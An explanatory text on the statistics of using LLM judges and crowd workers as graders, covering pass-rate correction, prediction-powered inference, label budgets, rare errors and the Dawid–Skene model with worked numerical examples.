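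*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, scored three LLM judges on the same 200 answers, all labelled by one person. The judges tended to err in different directions, and the study didn't find that a majority vote improved on the judge it had been using. It also ran one judge twice with identical instructions, and 5.5% of the verdicts changed. Rewording the instructions changed about as many, so without the repeat run the researchers might have attributed random variation to the wording.

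Rerunning the grader lets a developer measure this variation and average it out, but it doesn't enlarge the trusted set. Ten verdicts on one labelled answer show how consistently the grader handles that answer, but almost nothing about how it handles others. To estimate the grader's error rates more precisely, the developer mainly needs experts to label more answers.

Reusing a trusted set can inflate a grader's score. If a developer scores twenty graders on the same 200 answers and keeps the best, part of the winner's score is luck. The same is true of a prompt that the developer revised until it did well on those answers. The developer can correct for this by measuring the chosen grader again on labels that played no part in the choice. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), systems built around LLM judges rarely keep the two sets of labels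 separate.

### Correcting a pass rate

The correction formula introduced earlier divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's index, or J. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would pass 90% of answers if all were correct and 30% if all were incorrect. J is the difference between these rates, 0.6. A pass rate of 60% is halfway between 30% and 90%, so half the answers are correct.

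Errors in the measured rates have a larger effect as J shrinks. With the grader above, if the true specificity is 0.65 or 0.75 rather than 0.70, the corrected figure becomes 45% or 54% instead of 50%. A poor grader with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5 has a J of 0.1. If it passes 55% of the answers, the formula again gives 50%, but the right figure is 0% if its true specificity is 0.45 and 67% if it is 0.55. When sensitivity and specificity add to 1, the grader passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so its pass rate contains no information about the policy and the formula divides by zero.

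The corrected figure therefore needs a confidence interval. Lee and colleagues give one based on this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the pass rate on n new answers, θ is the corrected share of correct answers, q₁ and q₀ are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the trusted set. The invented trusted set from the first section has 120 correct answers and 80 incorrect ones. When the grader measured on that set passes 60% of 10,000 new answers, the variance of θ is 0.0024, and its 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels. Grading a million new answers instead of 10,000 would narrow the interval by only about 0.1 percentage points on each side.

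Lee and colleagues state that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide in one example with the same sensitivity and specificity. That example is unusually favourable because the grader passes 30% of the answers, exactly the share it would pass if they were all wrong. The estimate is therefore zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. At a pass rate of 60%, the variance formula gives about 640 labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers.

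In their simulations, with 200 labels and 1,000 new answers, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out. The group also tested the method by estimating six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' responses, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but at 18 to 27 percentage points, they were too wide to separate models of similar quality.

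### Labels on the policy being tested

Instead of measuring the grader once and reusing its error rates, a developer can have experts label a random sample of the answers being evaluated. *Prediction-powered inference* combines these labels with the grader's verdicts:

estimate = share correct among the labelled answers + λ × (share passed among all answers − share passed among the labelled answers)

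Suppose experts label 200 of the policy's 10,000 new answers and find 52% correct. The grader passes 63% of those 200 but only 60% of the full 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better answers than average. The method therefore lowers the experts' figure by that 3-point gap times a weight λ, which depends on how informative the grader is. For this grader the best λ is about 0.63, so the estimate becomes 0.52 − 0.63 × 0.03, or about 50%.

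Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares this method, in a version called PPI++, with the correction from sensitivity and specificity. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and PPI++ falls back on the expert labels alone. The correction has no such fallback, because it divides by J. The following figures apply the published variance formulas to the running example, with 10,000 answers, half of them correct, and 200 expert labels:

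| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 60% | ±1.0 points |
| Correction, from 120 correct and 80 incorrect answers | 50% | ±9.6 points |
| Expert labels alone, on a random sample of the new answers | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, on the same sample | 50% | ±5.5 points |

The raw pass rate has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is the only one of the four estimates that is wrong. The correction is the least precise of the other three, and is even less precise than ignoring the grader. However, its labels can come from another policy, so a developer could score twenty versions of a policy with one trusted set, while prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each version.

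Reusing the trusted set is safe only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every policy. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held both fixed and kept the accuracy on the new answers at 50%, but varied the accuracy in the trusted set from 25% to 75%. Their correction remained unbiased, but prediction-powered inference became biased because it relied on labels from a set with a different mix of correct and incorrect answers.

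Fiedler examined the opposite case, in which the grader's error rates differ between two models. In his simulations, model B was truly five points more accurate than model A, and the grader had a J of 0.3 on model A's answers. He then gradually made the grader better at judging model B. By the time its J on model B reached 0.6, the correction with shared labels gave a worse comparison than the raw pass rates. PPI++, which used labels on both models, kept coverage close to 95%.

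He found a real example in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two LLM judges then read the models' reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. One judge, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With the error rates measured on Qwen, the correction turned Gemma's pass rate of 69.9% into an estimated accuracy of 24.4%.

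The resulting estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, with Mistral Large as the judge, were:

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8 points) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction, labels on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction, labels on both models | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
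| PPI++, labels on both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

PPI++ used as many labels in total as the correction based on Qwen alone, and half as many as the correction with labels on both models. In biology, only PPI++ showed that Gemma was better, though it overestimated the lead by about ten points. Fiedler split the questions into labelled and test sets only once, so some of that error may be due to chance.

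The mathematics result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to reuse labels. The grader's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero, so a developer could reasonably have assumed that the grader's error rates were the same for both models. But the correction still produced a seemingly reliable nine-point lead for Qwen that didn't exist. An interval that includes zero may just mean there were too few labels to detect the difference.

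The simulations by Lee's group and by Fiedler don't contradict each other, because the two methods make different assumptions. The correction requires the grader's error rates to be stable, while prediction-powered inference requires labels from a random sample of the answers being scored. A developer can guarantee a random sample by drawing it properly, but can only check whether the error rates are stable, since that depends on the grader and the policies. Training the policy against the grader may change those rates.

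Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals. For comparisons between two models, he also recommends reporting the difference in J. If J is low or the difference is large, he advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for a method that gives a better-looking number. He prefers PPI++ when a developer can afford labels on each model.

### When a grader saves expert labels

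Experts can also grade the policy's answers directly, without the machine grader. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same number of expert labels to correct the machine grader's results. If half of the policy's answers are correct and the grader's sensitivity equals its specificity, both must exceed about 85% before the correction is more precise than expert labels alone. At 90%, the correction is more precise as long as the policy's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

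Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, examined the same question on a larger scale. Each of eight models judged the other seven models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions, making 56 pairs. The correction needed fewer expert labels than direct grading in only six pairs. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, where 100 labels gave as good an estimate as 145 would with direct grading. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the answer key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 is right on about 80% of these questions, so a judge can reach high agreement by marking almost every answer correct. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, no pair saved labels.

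These comparisons concern the correction from sensitivity and specificity. They don't apply to prediction-powered inference, which with enough labels is never less precise than the labels alone. For methods of that kind, Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a formula for planning a study. Let n* be the number of expert labels the developer would need without a grader, N the number of answers the grader judges, π the share of them that experts also label, and R² the squared correlation between the grader's scores and the experts'. Then

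1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π]

With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 machine scores, 65 expert labels give the same precision as 200 expert labels alone. Further machine scores add less and less, and the number of expert labels needed can never fall below n(1 − R²), where n is the number needed without machine scores. Here, that minimum is 60.

An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach. When half the answers are correct, a pass-or-fail grader needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 92%. The grader in the running example has an R² of 0.375, so a developer would need about 126 labels with the grader to match the precision of 200 without it. That R² is just below the 0.4 that Arawjo suggests a judge needs to be worth using, and he considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use at all. His software does not produce statistics from fewer than 15 expert labels. The developer has to estimate R² in a pilot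 study, and an estimate that is too high will leave the main study with too few labels.

### Choosing which answers to label

Random sampling is the simplest way to choose answers for the experts to label, and more elaborate schemes often gain little. For the correction, the ideal split between correct and incorrect answers depends on which error rate contributes more uncertainty. In the running example, the formula in Choi and colleagues changes the split from 120 correct and 80 incorrect answers to 79 and 121, which reduces the margin from 9.6 to 8.9 points. But experts have to label answers to find out which are incorrect. If half are, finding 121 means labelling about 242, and the calculation leaves out that work.

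A developer can also label more answers of the kinds on which the grader is less reliable. In Kim's example, R² is 0.8 for one kind of answer and 0.3 for another, with 500 answers of each kind. To match 200 labels without a grader, experts need to label 33 answers of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 if they spread the labels evenly. In the cases she examined, this approach saved at most 13% of the labels, and barely 2% when the two kinds differed only moderately.

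Dividing expert labels badly among groups of answers can increase the error more than dividing them well reduces it. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated experts labelling 200 of them. An ordinary random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points in the estimated accuracy. Giving each group labels in proportion to its size reduced the error to 2.5 points, but giving every group the same number raised it to 4.6, because many labels went to groups that contained few answers.

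### Rare errors

A few hundred labels can give a useful estimate of a policy's overall accuracy but little information about rare mistakes. Suppose a grader correctly rejects all 300 incorrect answers in a trusted set. If its true rate of passing incorrect answers were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of rejecting all 300. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n items without an error is 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 incorrect answers, all correctly rejected.

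Only the incorrect answers count towards this limit. If a trusted set of 300 contains 180 correct answers and 120 incorrect ones, a grader that scores perfectly could still have a false-positive rate of up to 2.5%. In a training run with 100,000 incorrect answers, up to 2,500 could then earn a reward. Running the grader repeatedly on the same 120 doesn't lower the limit, because every run leaves out the same types of answer. If one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that reliably fools the grader, a random sample of 300 will include no such answer 74% of the time.

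The experts' own mistakes also limit how low an error rate the developer can confirm. If the experts mislabel 1% of 3,000 items, a flawless grader would appear to make about 30 errors. The developer could not confirm an error rate of 0.1% without having the experts recheck those apparent errors.

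## Can graders be scored from their agreement alone?

All the estimates so far rely on known correct answers. When several graders have judged the same items, the Dawid–Skene model estimates each grader's error rates and the correct answers together, from the graders' answers alone.

### From patient records to crowdsourcing

When several doctors take the same patient's history, their records often differ, and there may be no way to tell which is right. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the right answers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They studied five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

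Medicine has many problems of this kind. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined standard to compare it with. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reports that astronomers later used the Dawid–Skene model to classify images, and bioinformaticians used it to estimate the error rates of algorithms. The model's graders can therefore be programs as well as people.

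A requester who pays several strangers to answer the same question is in the same position as someone comparing the doctors' records. *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang, 2010) extended the model to separate a worker's random errors from consistent biases, which a requester can correct.

### The model and its algorithm

The model has two sets of unknowns. The first is the class frequencies: π<sub>k</sub> is the share of items whose true answer is k. The second is the confusion matrices: θ<sub>j</sub>(k, l) is the probability that grader j answers l when the true answer is k. If the graders' answers to one item are y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>, y<sub>3</sub> and so on, then

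probability of these answers = ∑<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> × θ<sub>1</sub>(k, y<sub>1</sub>) × θ<sub>2</sub>(k, y<sub>2</sub>) × θ<sub>3</sub>(k, y<sub>3</sub>) × …

The sum covers every possible true answer because the right one is unknown. Multiplying the graders' probabilities is correct only if, among items with the same true answer, the graders make errors independently of each other. Real graders often violate this assumption, which is called *conditional independence*.

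The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all items i:

L(π, θ) = ∏<sub>i</sub> ∑<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> ∏<sub>j</sub> θ<sub>j</sub>(k, y<sub>ij</sub>)

Fitting the model means finding the class frequencies and confusion matrices that make L as large as possible.

Once those are known, the terms of the sum give the probability of each true answer. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which 20% of the items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Three annotators label an item 1, 1 and 2. Their confusion matrices are:

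| | Answers 1 when the truth is 1 | Answers 1 when the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 75% | 40% |
| Second annotator | 65% | 30% |
| Third annotator | 90% | 20% |

The two terms are

category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

so the probability of category 2 is 0.0768 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 89%, although most of the annotators chose category 1. The rarity of category 1 is only part of the reason. If the two categories were equally common, category 2 would still have a probability of 66%, because the first two annotators often answer 1 by mistake and the third rarely misses a true 1.

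In practice, both the answers and the confusion matrices are unknown, but each would be easy to estimate from the other. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm therefore alternates between them:

1. Guess the answer to every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses as an answer key, and estimate the class frequencies and each grader's confusion matrix by counting.
3. Use those estimates to calculate new probabilities for each item's true answer, as in the example above. The answers of reliable graders now have more influence.
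4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities. An item with a 70% chance of being correct counts as 0.7 of a correct item and 0.3 of an incorrect one. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

### Three graders and no known answers

A simplified case can be solved by hand. Suppose that graders A, B and C each mark the same 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect. Half of the answers are correct, each grader is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones, and their errors are independent. The developer has no labels and sees only this:

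| Verdicts | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 510 |
| A differs from B and C | 110 |
| B differs from A and C | 150 |
| C differs from A and B | 230 |

A and B agree on 510 + 230 answers, or 74%. A and C agree on 66%, and B and C on 62%.

Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b,

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which rearranges to

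2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Call 2a − 1 a grader's *edge*. It is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The three agreement figures then give three products:

edge of A × edge of B = 0.48

edge of A × edge of C = 0.32

edge of B × edge of C = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of A's edge. A's edge is therefore 0.8, B's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and C's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. The accuracies of A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 70%.

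Agreement between only two graders is not enough to determine their accuracies. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% and accuracies of 98% and 75% equally well.

The EM algorithm reaches the same solution more slowly. These are its estimates if it starts from a majority vote and keeps the simplifying assumptions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote as the answer key | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
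| After one round of reweighting | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After five rounds | 88.6% | 81.0% | 70.4% |
| In the end | 90.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

Scoring by majority vote overrates B and C because their mistakes get into the answer key. A is right on 54 of the 110 answers where B and C both disagree with it, but it is marked wrong on all 110. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure".

In this example, knowing the accuracies doesn't improve the combined verdicts. B and C together slightly outweigh A, so the weighted vote always matches the majority vote. It is right 90.2% of the time, hardly more often than A alone. The developer has still learned which grader to use, without labelling anything.

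The method needs many answers. On 200 answers, the measured agreement between B and C would typically be off by about 3 points. If it came out as 59% instead of 62%, A's estimated accuracy would be 96%, and at 65% it would be 86%. On 10,000 answers, the typical error is half a point, which changes the estimate of A's accuracy by about one point.

### The mirror solution

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. A's edge would then be −0.8, B's −0.6 and C's −0.4, giving accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. The graders would still agree with one another as often as before. For A and B, for example, 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 is also 74%. Every answer that was correct under the first solution would be incorrect under this one, and vice versa. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't help the developer choose between the two solutions, because both predict the same verdicts. With four possible answers instead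 of two, there are 24 equally good solutions, one for each way of matching the answers to the classes.

The developer therefore needs a little outside information. On a single gold item, all three graders would be right 50.4% of the time under the first solution and 0.6% of the time under its mirror image. If they all get it right, the evidence favours the first solution by 84 to 1. If only A is right, the item barely helps distinguish the two solutions, so it is safer to have a few gold items. Measuring the same graders' accuracy directly would take hundreds of labels.

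The alternative is to assume that most graders do better than chance. The majority vote in step 1 makes this assumption implicitly, and an algorithm that started from the reversed answers would end at the mirror solution. Pullin and colleagues make the assumption explicit in their software, which starts roughly as if each grader had already answered eight gold items in every class and got 60% of them right. They warn that this starting point would be too optimistic with, say, a hundred possible answers.

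The assumption is usually safe for ordinary crowds. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign in any of their datasets of annotators who deliberately answered wrongly, but they note that the model can't separate "the truth from the lies" if too many annotators do this.

### When the two kinds of error differ

Real graders usually have a different error rate for each class, and the classes are rarely equally common. For that case, Walter and Irwig count the unknowns and the independent numbers available to estimate them. With R graders and yes-or-no answers, there are 2R + 1 unknowns: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each grader, plus the share of items whose true answer is yes. The frequencies of the 2<sup>R</sup> possible combinations of answers provide 2<sup>R</sup> − 1 independent numbers.

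| Graders | Unknowns | Numbers available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three graders are again the minimum, but they leave no spare data for checking the model's assumptions. Adding a fourth leaves six spare numbers for testing how well the model fits.

In their example, three readers looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. All three found it in 34 men, and none found it in 1,513. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it, and that the readers wrongly reported it in 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0% of healthy men and missed it in 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of affected men. If the majority opinion had been used as the answer key, the readers would have seemed to miss it in only 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8% of affected men, because a man whom two readers missed would have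 counted as healthy.

The estimates for missed cases are very uncertain because only about 90 of the study's 1,692 men had the condition. The standard error for the first reader is 11.2 points, so a 95% interval would run from about 2% to 45%. A developer has the same difficulty with any rare type of answer, and more graders can help only if their errors are independent. Walter and Irwig point out that the first and third readers' similar results could also come from correlated errors.

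### A worker who almost always gave the same answer

Ipeirotis, in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, describes a job for advertisers who wanted to keep their ads off pornographic websites. Workers rated each site G (suitable for a general audience), PG, R or X (pornographic). A student intern could rate 200 sites an hour for $15, while workers on Mechanical Turk rated 2,500 an hour for $12.

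One worker, ATAMRO447HWJQ, marked nearly everything G. The algorithm used the answers of this worker and nine others to estimate that this worker gave a G to 99.947% of the G sites and 99.153% of the X sites.

A worker who always gives the most common answer can look accurate, like someone who always answers "Not Matching" in the search job. Ipeirotis simplifies the website job to two classes, with 85% of sites G and 15% X. Someone who always answers G is wrong on 15% of the sites, while an honest worker who is right 80% of the time on both classes is wrong on 20%.

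Agreement between workers gives the same false impression. Two honest workers with independent errors agree on 68% of sites (0.8² + 0.2²). The constant worker agrees with each of them on 71%, because that is how often they answer G. From these figures, the formula for three graders gives accuracies of 80% for the honest workers and 85% for the constant worker. These accuracies are all correct, but the constant worker, who scores highest, has provided no information.

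A constant worker is easy to spot in the confusion matrix because the row for X sites is the same as the row for G sites. In the Dawid–Skene model, this worker's answers multiply the probability of every possible truth by the same number, so they don't affect the result. The worker also doesn't count towards the minimum of three graders, so a requester with two honest workers and one constant worker effectively has only two graders and can't estimate their error rates.

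*Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, also detects the constant worker. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer, so the constant worker scores zero with everybody. But kappa is a poor measure of accuracy because, as Walter and Irwig explain, it falls when one class is very common, even if the graders' error rates stay the same. Two graders who are each right 90% of the time, independently, have a kappa of 0.64 if the classes are equally common but only 0.25 if one class makes up 95% of the items.

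### Ipeirotis's quality score

A worker can also have a high error rate and still be useful. Ipeirotis gives the example of the chief executive of AdSafe, the company that needed the ratings, who rated sites more strictly than the scale did. He rated 80% of G sites as PG and all PG sites as R, but was right about every R and X site. If 85% of sites are G and each of the other classes makes up 5%, his error rate is 73%. Yet his ratings are easy to interpret. A site he rates G or PG is certainly G, a site he rates X is certainly X, and a site he rates R is equally likely to be PG or R.

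Ipeirotis therefore scores workers by how much their answers reveal about the truth:

1. For each answer the worker gives, calculate how likely each true class is. Ipeirotis calls the resulting list of probabilities a "soft label".
2. Give the soft label a cost. If all mistakes are equally serious, the cost is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. A soft label of 99% for one class and 1% for another costs 0.0198, and one spread evenly over four classes costs 0.75.
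3. Average the cost over the worker's answers, and compare it with the cost for a spammer, whose answers have nothing to do with the truth:

quality score = 1 − (worker's average cost / spammer's average cost)

In the two-class job, every soft label for the constant worker is the mix of sites, 85% G and 15% X. Its cost is 0.255, the same as any spammer's, so the worker's score is 0. The honest worker's average cost is about 0.198, which gives a score of 0.22. In the four-class job, the chief executive scores about 0.81 despite his error rate of 73%.

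With two classes and equal costs, the quality score equals the R² that determines how many expert labels a machine grader saves.

A machine grader that consistently marks one point too low is like the chief executive. A developer can add the point back before using its marks. If nobody does, and training rewards only answers above a fixed mark, the policy gets no reward for some good answers, however high the grader's quality score.

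Ipeirotis also uses the score to argue against accuracy thresholds like CrowdFlower's 70%. A threshold gives good workers no reason to do better than the minimum, and it excludes people whose answers would still be useful when combined with others'. He proposes paying the full price to workers who meet the requester's standard and less to the rest, based on how many workers of the same quality it would take to reach that standard together.

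### Gold against repeated answers

Oleson and colleagues, who developed CrowdFlower's programmatic gold, objected that methods like this one need several workers to answer each item and identify bad workers only after the work is done, while gold catches them during the job. They also objected that workers get no explanation of their mistakes from a statistical model, while CrowdFlower's gold provided one.

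Defenders of the Dawid–Skene model reply that it uses every answer. When one question in five is gold, a requester who scores workers only on gold questions ignores the other four answers, whereas the model compares all five with other people's answers.

Whether gold or the model is cheaper depends on how many answers per item the requester wants anyway. If a job has 10,000 items with one answer each, making one question in five a gold question adds 2,500 answers, while having three workers answer every item adds 20,000. But a requester who already collects five answers per item, as in the search job described earlier, can use the model at no extra cost. Ipeirotis and colleagues accept that redundancy is "not a panacea", because large amounts of it are expensive.

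The objection about timing is only partly right. Agreement can be checked while a job is running, but only on items that other people have already answered. Passonneau and Carpenter compared each worker's answers with the current majority during their job, warned the worst workers and blocked five of 228, one of whom they later readmitted.

Neither objection matters much for machine graders. Extra verdicts are cheap, and a developer can have several graders judge a batch of answers before using any of the verdicts as rewards. The developer can also refit the model for each new version of the policy. If the graders' errors are independent, refitting would reveal a change in a grader's error rates without new expert labels, but three runs of the same grader don't meet that condition.

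### What the comparisons found

Sheshadri and Lease, in *SQUARE*, compared methods for combining crowd answers on public datasets for which correct answers were available. The tasks included judging whether a face was smiling and whether a tweet was positive. Averaged over the seven datasets with yes-or-no answers, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.2% |
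| Confusion matrices estimated from gold alone, 10% of items gold | 80.3% |
| Confusion matrices estimated from gold alone, 90% of items gold | 80.5% |
| Dawid–Skene, no gold | 82.2% |
| Dawid–Skene, 10% of items gold | 82.2% |

Dawid–Skene without gold did better than gold alone, and adding gold to it made no difference on average. However, it beat a simple vote by only three points, and the margin varied between datasets. On one dataset, the vote was right 93.9% of the time, and none of the more complex methods did better. On another, with only 100 items and 150 workers, there may have been too few answers to estimate the workers' error rates.

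The results changed when Sheshadri and Lease made the workers worse. They kept the record of who had answered which item but replaced the answers with simulated ones, and varied the workers' mean accuracy:

| Mean accuracy of workers | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, no gold | Gold alone, 20% of items | Dawid–Skene, 20% gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 82.2% | 75.3% |
| 65% | 67.2% | 85.3% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
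| 75% | 82.4% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| 85% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 95% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The model needs no gold when workers are good, but when they average 55% accuracy, its answers without gold are worse than coin flips. A likely explanation is the mirror solution, in which the model reverses the answers. At that average, many of the simulated workers are below 50%, so a majority vote can start the algorithm closer to the reversed answers. If the model had been 85% accurate on three datasets and had reversed the answers on the other four, scoring 15% there, its average would be exactly 45%. Gold questions show which workers are usually wrong, so a requester can reverse their answers.

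Sheshadri and Lease caution that the differences between methods are much larger in the simulation than in the real data, so the simulation may exaggerate them. They also didn't test these differences for statistical significance. The simulated workers made their errors independently, so the comparison may favor the model more than real work would.

Passonneau and Carpenter compared the crowd with trained annotators on a harder task. Annotators read a sentence containing a word such as "help" or "date" and chose the word's meaning from a dictionary's list, which could have more than a dozen entries. College students had labelled about 1,000 sentences for each of 116 words, mostly with one student per sentence. For 45 of those words, Passonneau and Carpenter then collected up to 25 labels per sentence on Mechanical Turk and combined them with the Dawid–Skene model.

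Even with so much repetition, the crowd's labels cost less, at $0.33 per finished label compared with about $0.70 for the students' labels. For 42 of the 45 words, including some on which the students had often disagreed, the model gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with a probability above 99%. Two students chose the same meaning of "ask" only 45% of the time, but the model's probability was above 99% for 83% of the sentences containing that word.

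These probabilities don't show that the labels are right, because the study had no independent answer key. With that many annotators, a model that assumes independent errors easily produces high probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, 25 annotators who are each right only 60% of the time might split 18 to 7, and the model would then give the majority's answer a probability of 99%. The crowd was also better than average, since workers needed a 98% approval rate and 20,000 completed tasks to qualify.

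The word "meet" shows that the model can be confident about a doubtful distinction. In 19% of the sentences containing "meet", the student chose the meaning "fill or meet a want or need", while the largest group of crowd workers chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The dictionary's editors later removed the second meaning. We can't tell from agreement who was right if the question has no clear answer.

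### Gold answers inside the model

A requester can also combine gold questions with repeated answers. Dawid and Skene's paper covers the case where the true answers are known and the confusion matrices come from simple counting. To combine the two methods, the requester fixes the gold answers in the model, and the algorithm infers the rest. For a gold item, the sum over possible truths has only one term, the one for the known answer. In the EM algorithm, step 3 leaves the gold items unchanged, and step 2 counts them with the others. Ipeirotis offered free software that works this way. It takes the workers' labels, any gold answers, and how serious each kind of mistake is, and returns corrected labels and each worker's error rates.

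A few gold items are enough to rule out the mirror solution. They do much less to correct the estimated error rates, because the algorithm counts a gold item no more heavily than any other. Take the earlier trusted set, in which the grader passed 108 of 120 correct answers, or 90%. Suppose the developer adds 10,000 unlabelled answers, and the model concludes that 5,000 of them are correct and that the grader passed 4,750 of those. The combined estimate of the grader's sensitivity is

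(108 + 4,750) / (120 + 5,000) = 94.9%

The experts' labels have hardly changed the model's own figure of 95%. That is good if the model's assumptions hold, because 5,000 answers are much better evidence than 120, but if they don't, the unlabelled answers outweigh the experts' labels. Something similar may have happened in the worst case of the SQUARE simulation, where gold alone reached 82.2% but the hybrid only 75.3%. Liu and colleagues' joint estimator, which also learns from unlabelled items, had the same weakness when its model was wrong.

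A developer can guard against this by keeping part of the trusted set out of the model and using it as a test. Suppose the model estimates the grader's sensitivity at 95%, but the grader passes only 108 of the 120 held-out answers that experts marked correct. The gap is unlikely to be chance, because a grader with a true sensitivity of 95% would do that badly only about 2% of the time. The developer should then recheck the 12 rejected answers and, if the labels are right, stop relying on the model's estimates.

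## What happens to agreement-based scores when graders share errors?

Suppose three new graders, A, B and C, judge a set of answers, half of which are correct. A and B are each right on 70% of the answers and always make the same mistakes. C is right on 80%, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A developer without labels sees that A and B agree on every answer and that C agrees with each of them on 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).

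The three-grader method from the previous section turns these figures into products of edges:

edge of A × edge of B = 1

edge of A × edge of C = 0.24

edge of B × edge of C = 0.24

The square of A's edge is 1 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 1, so the method scores A and B at 100% and C, the best grader, at only 62%. If the developer then combines the verdicts using these scores, A and B always outweigh C, and the combined verdict is right 70% of the time, less often than C alone. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't help, because the agreement figures are already exact.

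With trusted labels for 100 items, the developer would score the three graders at about 70%, 70% and 80%, give or take 8 or 9 points. One confirmed mistake is enough to refute a score of 100%, and the developer would find about 30. The developer would also see that A and B miss the same 30 items. Two equally accurate graders with independent errors would both be wrong on only about 9.

Real graders rarely make identical mistakes, but a much smaller overlap also distorts the scores. The correlation between two graders' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If the true accuracies stay at 70%, 70% and 80%, the method gives:

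| Correlation between A's and B's errors | How often A and B agree | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 75% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 79% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 85% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 62% |

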